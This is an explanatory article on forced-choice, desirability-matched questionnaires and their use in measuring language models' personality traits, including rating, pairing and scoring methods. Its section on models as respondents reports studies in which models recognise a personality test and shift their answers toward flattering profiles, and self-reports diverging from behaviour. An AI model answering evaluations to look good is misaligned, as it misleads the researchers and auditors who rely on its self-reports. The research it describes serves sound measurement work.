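# Forced-choice and desirability-matched questionnaires for measuring the values and traits of AI models

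## Self-report questionnaires, flattering answers and the forced-choice format

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents describe themselves by comparing statements instead of judging each one separately. In the desirability-matched version, the designer groups statements that sound equally good, so that no option is more flattering than the others. Psychologists developed the method to make personality tests harder to fake, and it spread into hiring. Since 2025, researchers have also tried it on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers to ordinary personality questionnaires tend to describe a likeable person.

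### Statements, ratings and keying

A trait questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, that each describe one trait or value. Most studies of the method measure the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: agreeableness (roughly, consideration for others), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability), neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) and openness (curiosity and imagination). The examples below come from a Big Five questionnaire that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji assembled from a public-domain pool of items in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026).

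| Trait | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers the score | Score that looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Have a good word for everyone | Cut others to pieces | High |
| Conscientiousness | Pay attention to details | Shirk my duties | High |
| Extraversion | Make friends easily | Keep others at a distance | High |
| Neuroticism | Get stressed out easily | Seldom get mad | Low |
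| Openness | Get excited by new ideas | Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas | High |

In the rating scale format, often called the Likert format, the respondent rates every statement separately, for example from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The scorer then needs to know each statement's keying, that is, whether agreement counts for the trait or against it. A positively keyed statement contributes its rating $r$ as it stands. A negatively keyed one contributes $8 - r$, so that a 1 on "Shirk my duties" counts as a 7 for conscientiousness. The trait score is the sum or average of these contributions. (Item response models, which later sections use, replace the plain sum with a statistical estimate, but they start from the same ratings.)

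Mixed keying protects against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with every statement regardless of content. Someone who answers 7 throughout scores 7 on each positively keyed statement and 1 on each negatively keyed one, which averages to 4, the middle of the scale, if there are equal numbers of both. Mixed keying does not protect against flattering answers. A respondent who answers 7 to whatever sounds good and 1 to whatever sounds bad scores 7 on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and 1 on neuroticism, with perfect consistency. The format allows this because the rating of one statement doesn't limit the rating of another. The scorer can't detect it from the answers alone, since a considerate person and an inconsiderate person trying to impress an employer both give "Respect others" a 7.

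Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for giving answers that look good instead of accurate ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who in 1953 described how people are more likely to claim a trait the more desirable they judge it to be. Big Five questionnaires are especially prone to this bias. The five traits were meant to be neutral, but most of the questionnaires ended up measuring four traits that people want more of and one they want less of. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) points out that the bias does more than inflate averages. People differ in how much they flatter themselves, so scores on two rating questionnaires can correlate partly because the same people flattered themselves on both. The scores also predict anything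 other than a rating questionnaire less well than they should.

### One pair from a matched questionnaire

Okada and colleagues' questionnaire contains this block (a block is a group of statements that the respondent sees together):

- Respect others.
- Remain calm under pressure.

The first statement is positively keyed for agreeableness, and the second is negatively keyed for neuroticism. Both have an average desirability rating of 9.00, the top of the scale, from two language models that the researchers used as raters. On a rating scale, a respondent trying to look good gives both statements a 7 and gains on two traits. In the forced-choice block, the respondent has to say which statement is the more accurate description. Leaning towards "Remain calm under pressure" counts as evidence of low neuroticism and as evidence against agreeableness relative to low neuroticism, so no answer can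 claim both traits in full.

In a plain forced choice, the respondent can only pick one statement or the other. Okada and colleagues used a graded forced choice, in which the respondent also indicates how strongly it prefers one statement, on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), with 4 meaning that the two are about the same. They randomized which statement appeared on the left.

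Options are matched on desirability because, as Martínez and Salgado (2021) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, a respondent who has trouble telling which option is the most socially acceptable will tend to choose the one that fits best. But the respondent could also answer "about the same", pick at random, or take whichever statement comes first. It is reasonable to expect people to draw on some self-knowledge when desirability doesn't decide the answer, but we need evidence before expecting the same of a language model.

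### From the Edwards schedule to item response models

Research on forced-choice personality questionnaires goes back to the 1940s. In the 1950s Edwards built the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which already had the main features of the modern method. It measures fifteen needs taken from Henry Murray's personality theory, including achievement, order, affiliation and dominance. Edwards collected desirability ratings for the statements and paired those with roughly equal ratings. In each of 225 pairs, the respondent marks the statement that is more characteristic of them. In 210 of the pairs the two statements concern different needs, and every combination of needs appears twice. The other fifteen pairs are repeats that check whether the respondent answers consistently.

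The schedule was scored by counting how often the respondent chose each need. Every respondent makes the same number of choices, so the counts always add up to the same total, and a high score on one need forces lower scores elsewhere. Such scores, called ipsative, show how one person's needs rank against each other. That suits a counsellor discussing the results with a client, which was the schedule's main purpose. It suits an employer much less, because a ranking within each applicant does not show which of two applicants is more conscientious. This problem took decades to solve, but employers used the schedule in recruitment anyway.

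In 2011, Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares introduced the Thurstonian item response model. It assumes that each statement appeals to the respondent with some unobserved strength, its latent utility, and that a choice reflects the difference between two such strengths. From many choices, the model estimates trait scores that can be compared between respondents. This weakened the objection that forced-choice scores don't allow such comparisons, and the format became attractive to employers again because of evidence that it predicts job performance and training success and is harder to fake than ratings. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* (2024) adds that the tests are usually shorter and that comparing two statements takes less mental effort than rating each one on a seven-point scale.

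### Language models as respondents

Researchers give questionnaires to language models to check whether a model keeps to an assigned character, to compare models, to audit them for bias or unsafe leanings, or to use them as stand-ins for human survey participants. These uses all depend on the model not simply choosing the answers that sound best. But developers train most models to be helpful and avoid giving offence, which pushes them toward such answers.

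Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, produced the finding that made the problem concrete. They took a standard 100-statement Big Five questionnaire with a 5-point scale and varied how many statements the model saw at once, from 1 to 20. Each batch went into a fresh session, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. If the answers reflected a stable profile, batch size should make no difference. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, it made a large one:

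| Trait | Mean score, 1 statement per prompt | Mean score, 20 per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction that people approve of. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. All eight models compared shifted the same way, but by very different amounts. When the number of statements per prompt rose from 1 to 10, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18. The paper's abstract compares 1.20 for GPT-4 with 0.98 for Llama 3, but the first figure comes from batches of 20 statements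 and the second from batches of 10. The larger and newer models shifted more.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Recognition only loosely matches the size of the shift, since the smaller Claude 3 model, Haiku, shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations, less than GPT-3.5. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which GPT-4 was given one statement per prompt and told that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its scores shifted about as far as they did with five statements at once.

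The researchers also tried to remove the shift. Paraphrasing the statements had no effect, which counts against the idea that the model was reciting memorised answers to familiar wording. Shuffling the order and changing the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) had little effect. Negating every statement, so that agreement counted against the trait, cut GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations. If the model had only been agreeing with everything, this version should have lowered its scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness. The scores still rose, though by less, so acquiescence can explain at most part of the shift. In a 2025 interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, study co-author Johannes Eichstaedt conjectured that the models picked up the pattern from human behaviour in their training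 text and from the last stage of training, which rewards answers that people prefer. Nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys in any particular way.

These models date from 2022 to 2024 and have long been superseded. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on four health questionnaires, with GPT-4o, o1 and a smaller version of each answering as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model reported better health or healthier habits when it saw all the questions together. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, GPT-4o mini averaged 17.5 when it saw the questions one at a time and 5.6 when it saw them all at once. But it reported more drinking when it saw the whole alcohol questionnaire.

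O'Malley warns that this design cannot isolate recognition of a test from other effects of a longer prompt, such as the extra text pulling the answers towards a clinical register. The baseline is also in doubt. When asked about one symptom in isolation, the models mostly answered near the middle of the scale or a little above it. Models may answer this way when they have no basis for choosing, although the alcohol answers do not fit this explanation. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's personality scores. Its one-at-a-time averages run from 2.87 to 3.64 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so part of the shift towards flattering answers could have started from no real answer instead of an honest one. The test with a single labelled statement suggests that recognition does matter, but it does not show that the baseline answers were honest.

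Newer models still produce attractive profiles on a rating scale. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, on a 5-point scale where people average 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion average of 3.10 was close to the human 3.18. Such scores do not prove flattery, since a model trained to be diligent and even-tempered might be describing itself accurately.

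To check questionnaire ratings against what models write, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, built two profiles of each of eight open models. One came from rating questionnaires. The other came from the probability the model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' messages, replies that earlier work with 681 human raters had linked to particular traits and values. A long and a short questionnaire ranked the same traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between the long questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only 0.26. Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to wording. Their explanation is that questionnaire statements name their trait almost openly, so a model can recognise it and give the approved answer. When the researchers reworded the statements to hide the trait,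 the models' answers became less consistent with each other.

Forced choice tackles the same problem by removing the approved answer while leaving the statements recognisable. Xiaoyu Li and colleagues compared forced-choice and rating versions of Big Five questionnaires on language models in 2025, and Okada and colleagues then added strict desirability matching and item response scoring. Even if forced choice prevents flattering answers, a model's self-report can still be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 statements about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing too readily. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings of their output was 0.09.

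### Less skew or less information

Researchers still disagree about whether the matched format removes the skew or only makes the answers less informative. Psychologists debated this about people before anyone tried the format on models. In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, Bäckström and Björklund (2023) argue from simulations that forced-choice and rating formats converge when the questionnaire is long and mixes positively and negatively keyed statements. In their view, forced choice captures the same information as ratings, including socially desirable responding, and it is better to reword statements until they sound neither good nor bad.

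Matching the statements closely in desirability should prevent much of the faking that comes from picking the more flattering option, but it may also leave the model with no basis for choosing. Suppose a model answers "Respect others" against "Remain calm under pressure" with a 4, both when the prompt asks for honesty and when it asks for the best possible impression. The comparison shows no faking, but this could be because the model held to an accurate self-description or because it had no basis for choosing and picked the middle of the scale every time. To separate these cases, a researcher needs respondents whose true scores are known. Okada and colleagues created 50 personas, each with a fixed Big Five profile that the model had to play, so that they could check how well the answers reflected the profile.

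## How the desirability of each statement is rated

Matching statements by desirability requires a numerical rating of how good each one makes a person look. If the ratings are wrong, one statement in a seemingly balanced pair may be more flattering than the other.

### Panels of human judges

Test developers have mostly followed Edwards in getting their ratings from people. A panel rates each statement, and the developer averages the ratings. Pavlov, Shi and colleagues (2021) noted in *Item desirability matching in forced-choice test construction* that the literature gives no consistent advice on how many judges to use or whether they should be experts or people like the future test-takers. It is also unclear whether to ask about desirability in general or in one particular setting. In *Expanding the methodological toolbox*, Hommel (2023) collected ratings from 14 earlier studies, whose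 panels ranged from 18 to 581 people. Panels are expensive. Hommel mentions a team that recruited and trained 157 judges to rate 1,470 statements.

The meaning of a desirability rating depends on the instructions given to the judges. In *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability*, Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) asked American adults to rate 500 trait adjectives from −3 (extremely socially undesirable) to +3 (extremely socially desirable), with about 200 people rating each word. They told the judges to go by society's expectations, because what society approves of can differ from what a judge personally likes. They used two multiple-choice questions to check that the judges had understood, and ten invented words, such as "northeloomed", to identify people who weren't paying attention. Other participants rated how positive each word was for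 them personally. The two kinds of rating are generally correlated, but for some words in the team's earlier German list there was little or no correlation.

### Language models as judges

Okada and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judges. They borrowed the instruction and the scale from earlier studies with people, and asked how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", from 1 (very undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very desirable). In each round they shuffled the 100 statements of their pool, split them into four prompts of 25, and told the model to return 25 whole numbers and nothing else. Each prompt started a fresh session. Thirty rounds with each of two models produced 60 ratings per statement, and the desirability score of statement $j$ is their mean:

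$$s_j = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{l}\sum_{r} x_{jlr}$$

Here $x_{jlr}$ is the rating that model $l$ gave the statement in round $r$. Shuffling matters because a model might rate a statement differently after a run of very unpleasant ones.

The scores run from 1.00 for "Cut others to pieces" to 9.00 for "Treat all people equally". "Don't talk a lot" is almost exactly neutral at 4.98, and "Am the life of the party" is mildly desirable at 6.47.

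The models' ratings were very consistent. Okada and colleagues measured the agreement between rounds with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 if every round produces identical ratings. It was .975 for GPT-5 and .980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two models' mean ratings correlated at .993, so asking again or using only one of the models would give nearly the same scores. The scores could still be wrong, since the two models probably learned from much of the same text and can share a mistake.

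Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had earlier used a looser procedure with more models.

| | Okada and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Statements rated | 100 | 120 |
| Scale | 1 to 9, with every odd number labelled | 1 to 10, with only the ends labelled |
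| Desirable for whom | An adult person | Not specified |
| Statements shown at once | 25 | 1 |
| Repetitions per model | 30 | 10 |
| Combined score | Mean | Median over the models |

Li and colleagues' prompt said "Please rate the degree of social desirability of each question", followed by a statement such as "Get stressed out easily", and required the model to explain its rating. The median keeps one model with unusual views from skewing the score. The ten repetitions probably added little, because the temperature was set to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

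Li and colleagues also tested whether wording affected the scores by comparing first-person and second-person versions of 37 statements across the six models. The two scores differed by more than one point in about 8% of the 222 comparisons, which they considered small enough to merge the versions. This variation is tolerable for their questionnaire, which allows a difference of up to two points within a block, but it would be far too much for that of Okada and colleagues, whose paired statements differ by at most 0.18.

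### Model ratings against human ratings

Hommel tested whether a language model could replace a human panel in rating desirability. He took a model that other researchers had trained on about 198 million tweets to tell positive text from negative, and trained it further on 2,740 statements and adjectives with published human ratings. On 521 others, its predictions correlated with the average human ratings at .80, compared with .66 for a version that rated only how positive the text sounded. Desirability therefore only partly overlaps with positive tone.

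Hommel also counted 31 statements or words (6%), including "self-centered", for which the model's prediction was off by more than two standard deviations of the prediction error. About 5% of normally distributed errors are that large anyway, so the correlation of .80 is more informative. It means that the predictions account for a little under two thirds of the variation in human ratings, which makes them useful for a first sort but poor for fine matching.

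*Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025) retested Hommel's model on German adjectives that people had come up with to describe themselves and others. About 15 people rated the desirability of each word from 0 to 100. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at .92 for adjectives from its training data but only .65 for new ones. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, received the same instructions as the human judges, and its ratings correlated with theirs at .95. It used the extremes of the scale more than people did.

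Okada and colleagues also found a correlation of .95 when they compared each of their two models' ratings with the human averages for 100 adjectives drawn at random from the list by Britz and colleagues. The models could have seen those averages during training, since Britz and colleagues published them in 2022. But GPT-4o matched the German ratings just as well, and those only appeared in a journal in 2025, so I doubt that memorised ratings are the main explanation.

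The larger gap is between adjectives and statements. The questionnaire contains sentences such as "Have a sharp tongue" and "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", which require a judge to interpret a figure of speech or take a view on a political opinion. Okada and colleagues did not compare the models' ratings of these sentences with human ratings of them. Similar data exist in Hommel's collection, which includes human ratings of 239 statements from the longer questionnaire that Li and colleagues' 120 come from.

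A correlation of .95 also leaves more room for error than the tight matching suggests. The scores of the 60 statements in Okada and colleagues' finished questionnaire have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Suppose that the models follow human judgment as closely on statements as they do on adjectives. The part of a score that human ratings don't explain would then have a standard deviation of

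$$2.9 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.9 \text{ points.}$$

The average difference within a pair is 0.03. So a human panel could easily rate two statements a point apart even if the models gave them identical scores. The correlation is so high partly because trait words fall into a good cluster and a bad one, as Leistner and colleagues found for their adjectives. Most of the correlation comes from telling these clusters apart, but matching depends on ordering statements correctly within a cluster.

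The scale's upper limit can also hide differences in desirability. Four statements in the questionnaire score 9.00, which is only possible if all 60 ratings were 9. Two of them, "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully", are paired with each other. A judge might find fairness much more admirable than finishing tasks but still give both a 9, because the scale has no higher number.

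Finer ratings might separate such ties, but they are only useful if they reflect differences that respondents would notice. In 2026, Tu, Shi and Zheng, three of Li's co-authors, proposed replacing expert ratings, which they describe as laborious and coarse, with continuous ratings from language models. They report that their method diagnoses personality traits better than existing forced-choice models on real assessment data. The method also changes the scoring to allow for differences in how respondents react to desirable statements, so the improvement can't be credited to the ratings alone.

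### Disagreement between judges

A mean can be very stable even when the judges disagree. The averages in Leistner and colleagues' study had a reliability of .98, which sounds like near-unanimity. But the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ judges depends on the agreement $\rho$ between single judges through the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $R_k = .98$ and $k = 15$, this gives $\rho \approx .77$. Two people rating the same adjectives agree noticeably less than two rounds of GPT-5 rating the same statements, where agreement was .975. The comparison is rough because the materials differ. Still, thirty rounds with one model are closer to asking one judge thirty times than to asking thirty judges, so the small spread between rounds is weak evidence of how much people would disagree.

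Matching statements by their average desirability can fail when raters disagree, because each respondent acts on their own opinion. Okada and colleagues paired "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", which the models scored at 4.90, with "Don't talk a lot", at 4.98. A human panel might also put both near the middle, but most people may feel indifferent about quietness, while the tax statement could appeal to half of them and annoy the other half. Nearly everyone would then find one statement more desirable than the other, but they would disagree about which. Okada and colleagues had dropped two statements about voting from the pool, partly because political attitudes affect the answers, but they kept the tax statement.

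Hommel reports that Pavlov and colleagues built better-balanced blocks by considering how much the judges disagreed as well as their average ratings. Test developers have begun to adopt the idea. The description of autoFC, a program for assembling forced-choice questionnaires, in the MaRDI software catalogue recommends agreement between the desirability ratings of the statements in a block as well as similar averages. Neither of the two studies on language models did this. Hommel suggests training models to predict the spread of human ratings along with the mean, which would help, although he also argues that a single prediction already reflects many people's views because the model learned from so much human text. That may be true of the average, but a single number can't show how much people disagree.

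### Whose norm the ratings describe

A statement's desirability also depends on the job a person is applying for and on their culture. In *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response*, Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021) studied how far 436 people agreed on the answer an ideal job applicant would give. Even the most closely matched blocks produced slight agreement on an ideal answer, and agreement rose noticeably when the matching was looser. The desirability of the statements differed between jobs, even in closely matched blocks. In Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, "Make friends easily" and "Get chores done right away" both score 8.07 for an adult in general, but an applicant for a sales job would probably find it easy to choose between them. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new ratings for each new language, culture or subject area, and warn that the ratings may reflect the norms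 of a majority.

The best argument for using models as judges is that resistance to faking depends on what the respondent thinks will impress. If GPT-5 is going to answer the questionnaire, its own idea of what looks good may be more relevant than a human panel's, and a mismatch with human norms would matter less. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped rate the statements, were among the nine models that Okada and colleagues tested. But they present the scores as estimates of a general norm for people, not a consensus among models, and they also gave the questionnaire to three Claude models that had no part in the rating.

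Neither study collected ratings of how desirable each statement is for an AI model. Okada and colleagues asked about desirability "for an adult person", which is defensible because their models answered the questionnaire in the role of invented people. Li and colleagues collected desirability ratings with a prompt that did not specify whom the statements described, then asked the models to answer according to their nature as an AI. Given such a prompt, a model most likely rates "Get stressed out easily" as a description of a person.

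Many desirability scores could change if the statements were rated for an AI model instead of a person. "Am the life of the party" flatters a person a little, but it is hard to see how it would praise an AI model, and Li and colleagues note that models have no real need for parties or friendships. "Have a vivid imagination" scores 7.93 for an adult, but from a model that people rely on for facts, it could suggest that the model makes things up. Okada and colleagues paired it with "Do things according to a plan", which also scores 7.93. For an AI model, though, the second statement might be clearly more desirable.

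Replacing "an adult person" with "an AI assistant" in the rating prompt would be easy, but working out which statements the change affects may be harder. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) had human annotators rate 300 questionnaire items on several properties, without seeing any model's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the annotators' agreement was .726 for social desirability and .098 for whether an item depends on specifically human circumstances.

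## How matched blocks are assembled and presented

Once every statement has a desirability score, the designer has to decide which ones to pair. Okada and colleagues wrote down the rules that an acceptable questionnaire has to satisfy, then used an optimisation program to find the closest matches in desirability within those rules. Pairing neighbours in a list sorted by score would also keep the gaps small, but some pairs would compare two statements about the same trait, and some traits might appear far more often than others.

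### Rules for choosing the pairs

The pool contained 98 statements, which can form 4,753 different pairs. The program had to select exactly 30 pairs under these rules:

- The two statements in a pair measure different traits.
- No statement appears in more than one pair.
- Each of the five traits appears 12 times.
- Each of the ten combinations of two traits, such as agreeableness with openness, occurs in three pairs.
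- Between 40% and 60% of the pairs combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one.
- Within each trait, at least 30% of the chosen statements are positively keyed and at least 30% are negatively keyed.

Thirty pairs use 60 statements, so the program could leave out the 38 that were hardest to place. The balance between trait combinations matters because a forced choice only shows how one trait compares with another. If agreeableness statements were mostly paired with conscientiousness statements, the agreeableness score would depend heavily on how conscientious the respondent was.

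The keying rules affect what the scores can measure, but they also make it harder to match statements on desirability. A pair with mixed keys usually puts a flattering statement beside an unflattering one. Neuroticism is the exception because a low score looks good, so "Get stressed out easily" (positively keyed, desirability 1.93) closely matches "Find it difficult to get down to work" (negatively keyed for conscientiousness, 1.95). The finished questionnaire has 12 mixed-key pairs, the fewest the rules allow, and all 12 contain a neuroticism statement.

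### Minimising the gaps

The program worked in two steps. Let $s_j$ be the desirability score of statement $j$, and let $x_{jk}$ equal 1 if statements $j$ and $k$ form a pair in the questionnaire and 0 if they don't. The program first looked for the set of pairs with the smallest possible worst gap $m$:

$$\min_{x,\,m} \; m \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_j - s_k|\, x_{jk} \le m \ \text{ for every candidate pair.}$$

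If a pair isn't in the questionnaire, the left side is zero and the condition has no effect. If it is, its gap can't exceed $m$, so lowering $m$ forces the largest gap down. Okada and colleagues started with the largest gap because the average gap can be small even when one pair is badly mismatched, and a respondent who wants to look good can exploit that pair.

Many different questionnaires can share the same worst gap. The program therefore kept $m$ at its minimum $m^\star$ (with a tolerance of one billionth for rounding) and chose among the remaining questionnaires by minimising the total squared gap:

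$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{j<k} (s_j - s_k)^2\, x_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \le m^\star + 10^{-9}.$$

Squaring means that a gap of 0.2 counts four times as much as a gap of 0.1.

In the resulting questionnaire, the scores of paired statements differ by an average of 0.03 points on the nine-point scale, and nine of the 30 pairs have identical scores. The largest gap is 0.18 points, between "Believe that others have good intentions" (7.43) and "Can say things beautifully" (7.62). No other selection of 30 pairs could make the largest gap smaller with these scores and rules, so a closer match would require more statements or weaker rules.

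In 16 pairs, both statements score above the neutral point of 5. In the other 14, both score below it, so the respondent has to choose between two unflattering descriptions, such as "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself".

### A six-statement example

The same procedure is easy to follow by hand with six statements from the questionnaire, all positively keyed, and their real scores:

| Trait | Statement | Short name | Desirability |
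|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Believe that others have good intentions | Intentions | 7.43 |
| Agreeableness | Accept people as they are | Accept | 8.75 |
| Conscientiousness | Get chores done right away | Chores | 8.07 |
| Conscientiousness | Pay attention to details | Details | 8.17 |
| Extraversion | Make friends easily | Friends | 8.07 |
| Extraversion | Am skilled in handling social situations | Social | 8.57 |

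The statements must form three pairs, with each statement used once and no pair containing two statements about the same trait. Only eight arrangements satisfy these rules, and each contains every combination of two traits exactly once.

| Agreeableness with conscientiousness | Agreeableness with extraversion | Conscientiousness with extraversion | Largest gap | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
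| Intentions–Chores, 0.64 | Accept–Social, 0.18 | Details–Friends, 0.10 | **0.64** | **0.45** |
| Accept–Details, 0.58 | Intentions–Friends, 0.64 | Chores–Social, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Intentions–Chores, 0.64 | Accept–Friends, 0.68 | Details–Social, 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Accept–Chores, 0.68 | Intentions–Friends, 0.64 | Details–Social, 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Intentions–Details, 0.74 | Accept–Social, 0.18 | Chores–Friends, 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
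| Intentions–Details, 0.74 | Accept–Friends, 0.68 | Chores–Social, 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| Accept–Details, 0.58 | Intentions–Social, 1.14 | Chores–Friends, 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| Accept–Chores, 0.68 | Intentions–Social, 1.14 | Details–Friends, 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.77 |

The top two arrangements tie for the lowest maximum gap, at 0.64. The first is chosen because its squared gaps sum to 0.45, compared with 1.00 for the second. The arrangement in the fifth row has a smaller sum of squared gaps than the second, but it was already excluded because its largest gap is 0.74.

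Pairing "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily" is a mistake here, even though both score 8.07 and someone matching by hand would probably start with them. It leaves "Believe that others have good intentions" with no partner closer than 0.74. In the full pool, other statements were available for that statement, so the program could pair the chores and friends statements, and they do form a pair in the real questionnaire.

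### Blocks of three, matched by hand

Li and colleagues made their questionnaire by hand and accepted much larger gaps. Each block has three statements, each about a different trait, and their desirability scores must be within two points of each other on a scale from 1 to 10. They built five versions from the same 120 statements and grouped each statement with different ones in every version. They averaged the scores to reduce errors specific to any one version.

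| | Okada and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements used | 60 of 98 | All 120 |
| Statements per block | 2 | 3 |
| Blocks | 30 | 40 in each of 5 versions |
| Partners per statement | 1 | 2 in each version, 10 in all |
| Largest gap | 0.18 on a 9-point scale (2% of its range) | Up to 2 on a 10-point scale (22% of its range) |
| Method | Optimisation program | By hand |

Li and colleagues' five versions let them average over ten partners for each statement, while nothing offsets a poor partner in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire. But averaging only helps if the mismatches go in different directions, and a statement at the flattering end of its range will usually be more flattering than its partners, whichever they are.

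The contrast between the two methods is also smaller than these figures suggest, because both questionnaires inherit the errors in the models' desirability ratings.

### What a gap leaves for a flattering choice

Relative to each scale's range, two points on Li and colleagues' scale are equivalent to about 1.8 points on Okada and colleagues' scale. A block matched within that margin could include both "Am the life of the party" (6.47) and "Get chores done right away" (8.07), and a respondent trying to impress an employer could easily tell which to choose.

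The best measurement of how a desirability gap within a pair affects faking comes from *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (Schulte, Kaup and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 283 people, most of them students, 119 pairs of work-related statements to compare on a nine-point scale. Participants answered first honestly and then as applicants for a project manager job. Afterwards they rated how desirable each statement was for that job, from 1 to 7. For each pair, the researchers compared the difference in desirability with how far the average answer moved between the two rounds.

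The correlation was .94, so the difference in desirability accounted for almost 90% of the variation in how far the answers moved. For a pair with no difference, the regression predicted a shift of only 0.10 standard deviations. Some of that correlation probably comes from the contrast between the 48 pairs that combined a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one and the rest. Answers to the mixed pairs moved much more, with almost no overlap. The relationship could be weaker among pairs that are already fairly close in desirability, where the choice between a gap of 0.18 and a gap of 2 matters.

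However, when Schulte and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 50 best-matched pairs, whose gaps were at most 1.17 points on the seven-point scale (about 20% of its range), the trait scores were no harder to fake than those from all 119 pairs. The researchers suggest that their item response model had already discounted the badly matched pairs, because nearly everyone answered them the same way when faking, which reveals little about the individual.

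This finding is less reassuring about Li and colleagues' questionnaire. They scored each block by simple points for first and last place, so choosing a flattering statement directly affects the score. A matching limit of 20% of the range is also nearly as loose as their own, so the result provides little evidence about a questionnaire matched as tightly as Okada and colleagues'. Schulte and colleagues still advise starting from a pool large enough to discard statements that have no good partner.

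### Choosing, ranking and grading

The designer also has to decide how respondents answer each block. The usual formats differ in how much they reveal about a respondent's ranking of the statements.

| Format | What the respondent does | Comparisons it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two | Picks the statement that fits better | 1 of 1 |
| Choose one of three | Picks the statement that fits best | 2 of 3 |
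| Choose most and least of four | Picks the best-fitting and worst-fitting statements | 5 of 6 |
| Rank three | Puts all the statements in order | 3 of 3 |
| Grade a pair | Says which statement fits better and by how much | 1 of 1, with its strength |

A full ranking of $n$ statements gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. Larger blocks therefore yield more information from the same number of statements, but they are harder to match and harder to answer. Li and colleagues used rankings of three statements and suggest that others try pairs, or blocks of four in which the respondent chooses "most" and "least".

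Grading recovers some of the information lost in a plain choice. Schulte and colleagues' sample item has "I work hard for my goals" at one end of a scale and "I stay calm under pressure" at the other. Someone who slightly prefers the first statement and someone who strongly prefers it would give the same answer in a plain forced choice, but different answers on this scale. Market researchers used graded comparisons before personality researchers did, sometimes by having people divide a fixed number of points between two products.

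In the largest direct comparison with human respondents, Zhang, Luo and Li (2024, *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales*) tested forced-choice and rating questionnaires, each with two, four and five answer options. With two options, the ratings were more reliable, meaning that they contained less random error. With four or five options, the two formats were about equally reliable, so graded forced choice avoids the lower reliability of the two-option version.

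Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) simulated 960 conditions in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*. They found that more answer options generally made trait scores more reliable and easier to compare between respondents, though reliability also depended on how the pairs were keyed.

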